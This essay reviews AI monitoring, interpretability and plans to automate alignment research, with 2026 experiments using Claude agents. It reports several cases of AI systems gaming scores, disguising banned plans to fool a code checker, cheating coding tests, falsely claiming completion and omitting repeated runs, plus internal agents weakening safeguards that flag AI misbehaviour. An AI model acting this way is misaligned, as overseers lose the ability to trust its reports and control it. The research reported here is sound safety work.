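Even a fairly accurate monitor could fall short of that standard. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful plans and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations. If 10 conversations in 10 million involve a harmful plan, the monitor will probably catch nine or ten of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff could use the alarms to decide what to examine more closely, but they couldn't shut down a model after every alarm.

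The same monitor could be useful as a second check. If a monitor of written reasoning misses 10 per cent of harmful plans and a monitor of activations misses 30 per cent, the two together miss only 3 per cent, provided their failures are unrelated. But a model trying to avoid detection might find plans that get past both.

### Which proposals can use these tools

The most generous reading of Amodei's goal gives Anthropic until the end of 2027 to meet it. The team's change of direction may help, because detecting most problems doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. But interpretability tools can't yet "reliably detect most model problems" when their own developers won't use them as a primary defence.

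The stronger tool that the 2022 proposals needed hasn't arrived either. None of the methods above can find a model's search process and give it a new target, so "Just Retarget the Search" still can't be carried out. Turning up a feature made Claude talk about a bridge at every opportunity, but it didn't make Claude plan how to achieve a goal involving the bridge. The methods also can't show that a model has no goals, so microscope AI still lacks its safety check.

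Proposals that still help when interpretability tools are weaker than hoped have done better. For example, a debater could cite a description of its opponent's activations. Developers deciding whether to release a model can look for signs that it recognised their tests, and give its good behaviour less weight if it did. Google DeepMind's approach to safety can also use weaker tools, since it relies on interpretability only to support its other methods. The proposal to flag deceitful answers can use them too, as long as missing one answer isn't catastrophic.

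Proposals that train a model against the tool still need a much better tool. An investigator who reads that a model was planning to deceive someone can look for other evidence, but a model rewarded when the tool's descriptions are innocent may learn to hide its plans from the tool.

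## Is leaving alignment research to future AI a plan?

The other tool that proposals most often assume is an AI that can do alignment research. Critics consider this the clearest case of deferral, because the missing tool is meant to solve the problem its developers haven't solved. Supporters think it is the most realistic approach available, and that the AI can be much weaker than the systems it helps align.

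### OpenAI's plan

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu said that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one would probably be very hard. They aimed instead to build and align an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people.

The plan had three parts. First, OpenAI would train models on human feedback. Second, it would train models to help people judge the work of more capable models, because people can't judge all of it themselves. On one summarising task, people who saw a model's criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws on average. Third, it would train models to do alignment research, while human researchers spent more and more of their time reviewing the results. Leike and his co-authors thought they could build such models with existing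 ideas, partly because the models would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields.

They acknowledged that an AI assistant's small biases might grow once people used it to judge other models, and that lessons from current models might not carry over if AI changed abruptly. Worst of all, the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless they were properly aligned. In that case, they wrote, OpenAI wouldn't get much help from its own systems, but they didn't say what the company would do instead.

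Leike defended the plan at greater length that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He described the AI researcher as a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. It wouldn't have to be fully aligned. It could leave some flaws it had detected unreported, provided people had another way to find them and threw out any work they couldn't check rigorously. It could do without internet access, long-term memory and goals of its own, and it could be expensive to run because it wouldn't have to compete with other AI products.

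### A deadline and a promise of computing power

OpenAI turned the idea into a project in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to align superintelligence. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan as building this researcher and "then using it to solve the rest of the problem", though the rest could be most of the problem.

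The announcement met more of the requirements for a plan than the 2022 document. It set a deadline of mid-2027 and described a test in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Success would also require convincing other researchers in machine learning and safety. The fallback had little detail. If the team couldn't reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately".

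The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

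None of this shows whether an AI can do alignment research. The project ran into trouble over access to chips, which OpenAI already had and didn't need to invent. With a yearly figure, the team could at least have shown early on that it wasn't getting its share.

### Why a weaker AI might be enough

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the clearest argument for first trying to build an AI that can do alignment research. He uses the term "alignment MVP", adapted from Leike's "minimal viable product", for AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

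Carlsmith compares two ways people could build an aligned superintelligence: they could work out how by themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP and work out the rest with its help. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could succeed alone, they could therefore also succeed with an MVP, and they might succeed with one even if the problem is too hard for them alone.

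The reductions that mathematicians use leave only modest extra work, so the new problem can't be much easier than the old one. Here the extra work could be enormous, but fast AI researchers would do it, so the first AI researcher could be much easier to align than a superintelligence. This is a good reply to critics who say that building the missing tool requires solving the hard problem first. Soares's version of that problem is keeping an AI aligned after a sharp left turn, and a human-level researcher may not have taken one.

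But Carlsmith compares only what people could achieve, and failure may be more dangerous with AI. People who ask an AI for a solution may get a wrong answer and believe it, whereas people who work without AI and find no solution will probably know that they haven't found one.

OpenAI's worry that useful models may already be dangerous also remains. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of first-rate alignment research. If so, the useful ability arrives no later than the dangerous one. He infers that somebody will probably have AI capable of doing the research for at least some time before any loss of control. He leaves open whether people could get it to do that research safely. His argument also doesn't show how long that period will last, and a few weeks might be too short to be useful. This is partly why he thinks it would be extremely important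 to hold back more capable AI even after someone has built an alignment MVP.

### Is research easier to check than to do?

Both routes depend on people being able to recognise good alignment research. Leike argues that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Most football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and most people can compare two phones without being able to build one.

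His best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment at the conference, review committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since they may have made the same mistake.

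Leike himself gives exceptions. Without a laboratory, buyers can't tell whether a food supplement contains what its label claims. Checking also gets harder when the author is trying to deceive the checker. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would approve the code. If the code might be dangerous, reviewers can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

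He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to check than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too, because whoever solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is true, but people judging a colleague's work usually have evidence beyond the work itself. As Carlsmith points out, they may have good reason to believe that the colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they may not have it with an AI. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people had spent ten years unable to tell whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about alignment, although both were honest.

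Carlsmith thinks some kinds of alignment research are much harder to check than others. Checking is easiest when success means a higher score, such as on a test of a model's honesty, and still fairly easy in ordinary experimental science and mathematics. It is hardest in what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, as in philosophy. Deciding which dangers a safety plan has to cover often takes conceptual research.

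### Each generation assesses the next

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, set out how a company might carry out the proposal in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They number successive AI systems Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on:

1. People establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
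2. Many copies of Agent 0 and a team of human researchers study how to align Agent 1.
3. They combine all their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2.

The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. People do less as the process goes on. Early on, they choose the research questions and put the assessment together. Later, they are more like a funder reading reports on the work it has paid for.

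In a long chain of assessments, each one has to be very reliable. If each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the first ten will all be right only 82 per cent of the time. One mistake could ruin the later assessments, because a scheming agent would then help to assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on a company whose agents are not trying to sabotage the research, but whose assessment is convincing and wrong. They leave aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since people would at least know that they had failed.

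### Errors that survive review

A task is called crisp if experts can agree on whether someone has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people reliably recognise one in a photograph. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

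Alignment research has many of these because researchers can't run the test they care about most, which is giving a powerful AI a real chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it takes it. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how far a result on the substitute applies to the real system.

Human scientists get such judgements wrong too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Physicists corrected this mistake because they kept doing experiments, including Michelson and Morley's in 1887, and because Einstein offered a better theory in 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because a company that trusts an over-optimistic assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

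Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that people will find errors in AI research harder to catch than errors in human research:

- Training rewards research that reviewers approve of. If reviewers catch 90 of an AI's 100 errors, training will mostly remove those 90 and leave the 10 they missed.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
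- Agents that share training data, or are copies of one another, tend to make the same mistakes.
- AI can produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry, and so that nobody notices how the papers depend on one another.
- A solution for superintelligence may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

They support this with figures that AI companies published in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of attempts. These figures show that AI systems produce misleading work, but they are weaker evidence about errors that survive review, because the companies caught these cases. The claim that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is still a prediction.

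### Ten papers that share one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all assuming the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose researchers start out thinking that Agent N+1 is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. After ten passes, the probability that the agent is scheming is

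(1/1,024) ÷ (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming agent would then pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten becomes

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability that the agent is scheming after ten passes is 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9 per cent. A company that treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

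Increasing the number of papers of the same kind from ten to 100 would lower the risk only from 9.2 per cent to 9.1 per cent. Adding one equally good test that didn't rely on the theory would lower it to 4.8 per cent. Research that reduced the chance of the theory being false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lower it to 1.1 per cent. A company with thousands of AI researchers should therefore care more about how varied their methods are than about how much they publish.

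This calculation is possible only because, in the example, we know what the papers have in common. In practice, nobody may know. The shared error could come from the agents' training, human reviewers' shared biases, or the methods of the whole field. It could also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once. A company could simplify its assessment by relying on a few key papers, but then it has to trust whoever chose them.

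Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing scalable oversight methods solve this. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into the steps of a logical argument, so that a judge can settle the claim by checking one disputed step. A judge can't settle a safety assessment this way, because it combines many probabilities that depend on one another.

### Starting with work that people can test

Carlsmith wrote before Bowkis and colleagues, but his essay contains a reply. He would first automate the research that people can test by experiment or proof, then use a great deal of that automated research to find better ways of checking everything else. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields reach the same results with the AI's help. If a checking method works there, that is some evidence that it would work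 on alignment research that people can't easily judge.

This may sound circular, because people would be building an AI that can do conceptual research before doing much of that research themselves. Carlsmith answers that people wouldn't need to do much new physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is "cautiously optimistic" that the same is true of alignment, though he allows that building the first such AI might require a conceptual breakthrough.

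Carlsmith's reply works better for individual papers than for assessing whether an alignment MVP is safe. He accepts that this assessment means fitting many kinds of evidence together, which is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues would add that even a routine experiment involves judgement, such as deciding which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did. Automating the experiments first leaves the final judgement to people, which is reasonable as long as they can still understand the system they are judging.

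Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He was more optimistic than ever. Developers had corrected a lot of bad behaviour with simple changes to training, and Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code. He still thought people only needed to build a model that was as good as they were at alignment research and that they trusted more than themselves to do it well.

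He conceded, though, that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. He also conceded that they had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though these had been the focus of their scalable oversight research for much of 2025. He suggested that researchers work in areas where they can measure success, let models try many ideas and keep the best, and have models replicate the most interesting results many times.

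Replication would catch accidental mistakes but not a mistake that every copy of the model makes, for the same reason that 100 papers were hardly better than ten. Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised this in a comment on the essay. He added that researchers can't separate the fuzzy part of the work and check it on its own, because an agent constantly makes small judgements, even about which results to plot.

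In April, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. His team had therefore set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, because progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems under weak human supervision. He and his critics largely agree about what is missing but disagree about how far AI can be trusted to help supply it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided the difficulty of evaluation by choosing problems that public benchmarks already measure.

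### Who checks the first AI?

Some critics don't think they need to examine the details. In their view, a company that intends to leave alignment to AI has conceded that the problem is too hard for its own researchers. They also argue that the company doesn't know how hard the problem is and intends to use a method nobody has tried, when failure could kill everyone.

The concession alone is a weak objection, because people often build machines to do things they can't do themselves. Carlsmith notes that critics mock companies for wanting AI to do their "alignment homework", but rarely complain when AI does cancer research. The rest of the objection is stronger. If an AI-designed drug doesn't work, researchers can find out in a trial and try again. A company that can't count on a second attempt at alignment should say plainly how risky its approach is, and should want more time. OpenAI published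 the risks in 2022 but didn't say that any of them would stop it from building more capable systems. Its defenders could argue that a less careful company would get there first, which may be a reason to go ahead but doesn't make the method more likely to work.

Wentworth complained that when one AI checks another, people still need some other reason to trust the AI doing the checking. They would also struggle to notice its mistakes, because they are relying on it to find problems they can't find themselves.

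One reply is that engineers often make reliable systems from unreliable parts. If a computer keeps three copies of a file, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03 per cent. But the extra copies are useless if a single fault corrupts all three. Copies of the same AI model may well fail together, and nobody has a theory of how they fail that is as good as the theory behind data storage.

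A better reply is that the chain begins with people. In the scheme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Agent 0 can be weak enough for human researchers to examine it directly and read everything it writes. Each agent then has to vouch only for a slightly more capable one, and if it reports it can't, the company can stop. This answers the complaint about the first AI, but it doesn't show that the tenth is safe, and it assumes the company would be willing to stop.

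### How much are people handing over?

People can delegate alignment research to different degrees, depending on how much of the course they have set themselves:

- AI watches a model's training for signs of cheating, which developers already have it do.
- AI designs better versions of a known method, such as debate, to meet criteria that people have written down.
- AI works towards a goal that people can recognise but not define precisely, such as making models more honest.
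- AI decides what to research, does the research and tells people whether the next system is safe.

Giving AI the tasks at the top of the list hardly counts as deferral. If an AI fails to improve debate, its developers lose some time but still know what they wanted. For tasks at the bottom of the list, they rely on the AI to figure out what the problem is as well as to solve it.

Carlsmith's alignment MVP doesn't require people to go that far. They could let the automated research run and step in if they noticed a problem in time. But a company could move down the list without deciding to. If its current methods stop working on more capable systems, and its AI researchers work much faster than its staff can read, human review may become a formality.

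Delegating a research task to AI is a reasoned handover if people have a good way to find out whether the AI got it wrong. They can do this for a proof that a computer can check, and for a training method that they can try on today's models. Nobody yet has a good way to check the overall safety assessment of a system more capable than the people and agents assessing it. A company that expects AI to produce that assessment, and has no independent way to check it, is deferring the problem.

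OpenAI's 2022 approach was a bet with well-stated risks. The Superalignment team came closer to a plan, but it lacked secure resources and a real fallback. Leike's current approach is a reasoned handover for work whose results his team can measure, but the final step is much less certain. He argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher could too, but nobody knows whether people could.

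A company could fall back on stopping if an agent can't align its successor, but this works only if somebody notices the failure, and Bowkis and colleagues describe a failure that nobody notices. The company would therefore also need a rule for stopping that doesn't depend on the assessment's conclusion. It could refuse to deploy a system whenever most of the evidence rests on one untested assumption, or whenever outside researchers using other methods can't reproduce the main results. In the example of the ten papers, the first rule would have stopped a company that had calculated the risk at 0.1 per cent, as long as someone had spotted the assumption.

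## What have automated alignment researchers achieved so far?

Anthropic has begun to test whether AI can do alignment research. In two experiments published in 2026, researchers gave teams of Claude agents an alignment problem and let them come up with ideas, run the experiments and decide what to try next. In both experiments, the agents could get a numerical score for every idea, and they did very well. Agents have done much worse at research that nobody knows how to score.

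### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment, by Wen and colleagues, on weak-to-strong supervision. In this method, a weak AI model teaches a stronger one by showing it answers that the weak model considers good. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system more capable than they are. If the strong model only copies its teacher, it will also copy the teacher's mistakes. The hope is that it can instead work out what the examples were meant to teach and outperform the weak model.

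The researchers measured this with a score called "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that gets 75 per cent right has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

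The teacher and student were both small open models from the Qwen family, and the student had about eight times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two researchers first spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had somewhere to run code, a server that returned the PGR for any idea it submitted, and a forum for sharing findings. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

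The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and the people were refining known methods. But a company can buy more agent hours much more easily than it can hire researchers, so being able to work more hours is part of what makes agents useful.

To keep the agents from duplicating work, the researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their progress badly, because it kept them from running small tests before committing to large ones, as they did when left to themselves.

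### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The researchers also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be because the trial covered one idea and used a simple scoring method. But it warns that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, so their methods may fail elsewhere.

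Some agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In a coding task, the student had to predict whether a program was correct, and an agent ran the program on some tests and read off the result. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified them. Anyone who read the methods could see that they didn't involve learning from a weak teacher, but subtler tricks would be harder to catch.

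A more basic limit of PGR is that calculating it requires the correct answers, which people often won't have when they supervise a system much more capable than themselves. They could let agents develop a method on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without known answers, but this works only if the method carries over. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is one reason not to assume it will.

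### Ten failures that people can already measure

The August experiment, by Chen and colleagues, was closer to the work companies do before releasing a model. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each had several public benchmarks (standard tests).

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours improving a small open model. They could change the training objective, build their own training data, or alter the model's activations directly. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents couldn't train on the benchmarks or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

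Before testing a method, an agent had to write a short paper explaining it. Another copy of Claude checked that the code matched the paper. The agent couldn't edit the paper after seeing the results, so it couldn't invent a better rationale for a lucky success.

Chen and colleagues measured success by "safety headroom closed", which is how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covers. For one benchmark, where 1 is a perfect score,

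headroom closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this figure across three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 0.5 to 0.7, another from 0.6 to 0.76, and a third from 0.4 to 0.43. It closes 40, 40 and 5 per cent of the headroom. The ordinary average is about 28 per cent, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 20 per cent. If the third benchmark hadn't improved at all, the overall score would have been zero.

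The agents improved the overall score for all ten failures, but in two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, they closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the headroom.

For all ten failures, the leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models too. For example, the method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Variety in the benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised for only one benchmark didn't find a method that generalised.

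The best evidence comes from an audit with a tool called Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new situations meant to provoke each failure, talked to the model for up to five turns, and graded the model's worst behaviour. The agents had not optimised for this audit, and the researchers had not used it to choose which methods to report. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Still, the agents, the code checker and the auditor were all Claude models, so they could have had the same blind spot.

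### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, overtaking it after about six hours on average. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

The comparison favored the agents. The people never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't revise them, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Another version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized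 Alignment Failures* (2026), calls the human proposals "one-shot ideas". Its title also drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already understand well.

The agents seem to have won mostly by running many cheap tests rather than by having better ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one approach from the existing literature. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea relied on the same main mechanism. When the researchers started 30 runs from human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in another 30, the two groups did about equally well, so the starting idea seems to have made little difference.

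Another test resembles the proposal that each generation of AI should help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. But Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so the result is weaker evidence than the audit results in the main experiment.

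### What a better score can hide

A post-training fix could also damage something the tests didn't measure well. All ten models followed instructions less accurately after the winning methods were applied, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed the check on general abilities, but that check used only 200 prompts and couldn't reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so passing it ruled out only a large loss of ability.

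Chen and colleagues describe their evaluations as proxies for how a model would misbehave after release. They also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Companies use a lot of that training to make models better at coding and other long tasks, so a model that stopped deceiving people in the tests might learn to deceive again if deception helped it finish its work.

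The researchers found that agents tried to cheat here as well, in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent kept retraining essentially the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a banned plan so that the code checker would approve it. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and one that did might have succeeded.

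A model can score well on alignment tests and still be misaligned if the tests miss the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in a partly trained model. The model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Agents working only from those evaluations would have had no reason to fix the misalignment.

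### The same model without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the August results, on two research questions that had no score to optimise. The questions came from unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the original authors judged the agents' work. One question, which was close to alignment research, was how a language model's different personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer resembles its training data.

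Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 to spend on running Claude and separate credits for experiments. The human researchers running the study scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents were technically capable. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most people the researchers surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the researchers' early ideas.

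The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into problems. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that the model's internals held no useful signal. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though their own AI reviewers were still rejecting the papers.

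The automated researchers responded to criticism mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more honest but left the original questions unanswered. A human researcher whose main idea had failed after one day might have spent the remaining five days trying something different.

The agents didn't significantly cheat, unlike some of those in the Anthropic experiments. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents may have cheated less because they had no automatic score to game, but two projects are too few to tell.

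The study has several other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The instructions required a paper, so an agent couldn't just report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, although it spent its money too fast rather than too slowly. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

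### A score is not always enough

A test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, complicates the contrast between scored and unscored work. Epoch asked two models to invent a new training method and gave them a score to improve (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each could use 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

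On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. Its method also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's report left its repeats out, so people had to check everything before they could tell how little the models had achieved.

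Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, but they still didn't match the original result. Neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. So the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as having one.

The results most likely differ from those of the August experiment because the two tasks required different kinds of improvement. Agents could make progress on sycophancy by adjusting methods from the literature and trying again every half-hour. Epoch AI wanted an advance over a strong existing method, and small adjustments didn't produce one. Agents can use a score to check whether an idea worked, but they still have to find a good idea. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a wider evaluation of research agents, similarly concludes that they work more like "engineering optimizers" than fully autonomous researchers.

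### What agents do inside AI companies

Controlled experiments can miss how people use agents in practice, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over and step in when something goes wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its researchers still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

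OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded with no human help:

| Task | Earlier in 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
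| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

The rates for both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may be due to researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The figures cover AI research in general, so they don't measure how well agents do at alignment.

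The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". The researchers said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were covered in the interviews, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The agents' poor research judgement may therefore be temporary, and results from models released in the summer of 2026 may already understate what the newest models can do.

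By Anthropic's own measure, which relies partly on Claude's ratings, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But The Rundown AI notes that this progress may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

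The newest models have had more mixed results on less tidy work. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Agents with access to a company's systems can also make its safety work harder. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, EconoTimes reported. Scoring the agents on finished tasks would not necessarily have revealed this.

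### Who makes the tests?

Part of the missing tool now exists. When people have built a good test for an alignment failure, agents can search faster and more cheaply than people can for ways to reduce it. The dispute is now about work that has no reliable score, such as noticing a new kind of failure, deciding how to measure it, and judging whether a model that passes every test is safe.

Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks and agents looking for methods that improve the scores. This would already save researchers a lot of time. But people would have to keep making new benchmarks, since more capable models outgrow the old ones, and they can't make one for a failure they haven't noticed. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing for these failures would take days too, so agents would lose the quick feedback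 that helped them in August.

Alignment could fall behind for the same reason. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that training AI on tasks with checkable answers may make it better at increasing capabilities than at alignment research. Such AI could then speed up the development of dangerous systems while doing less to make them safe.

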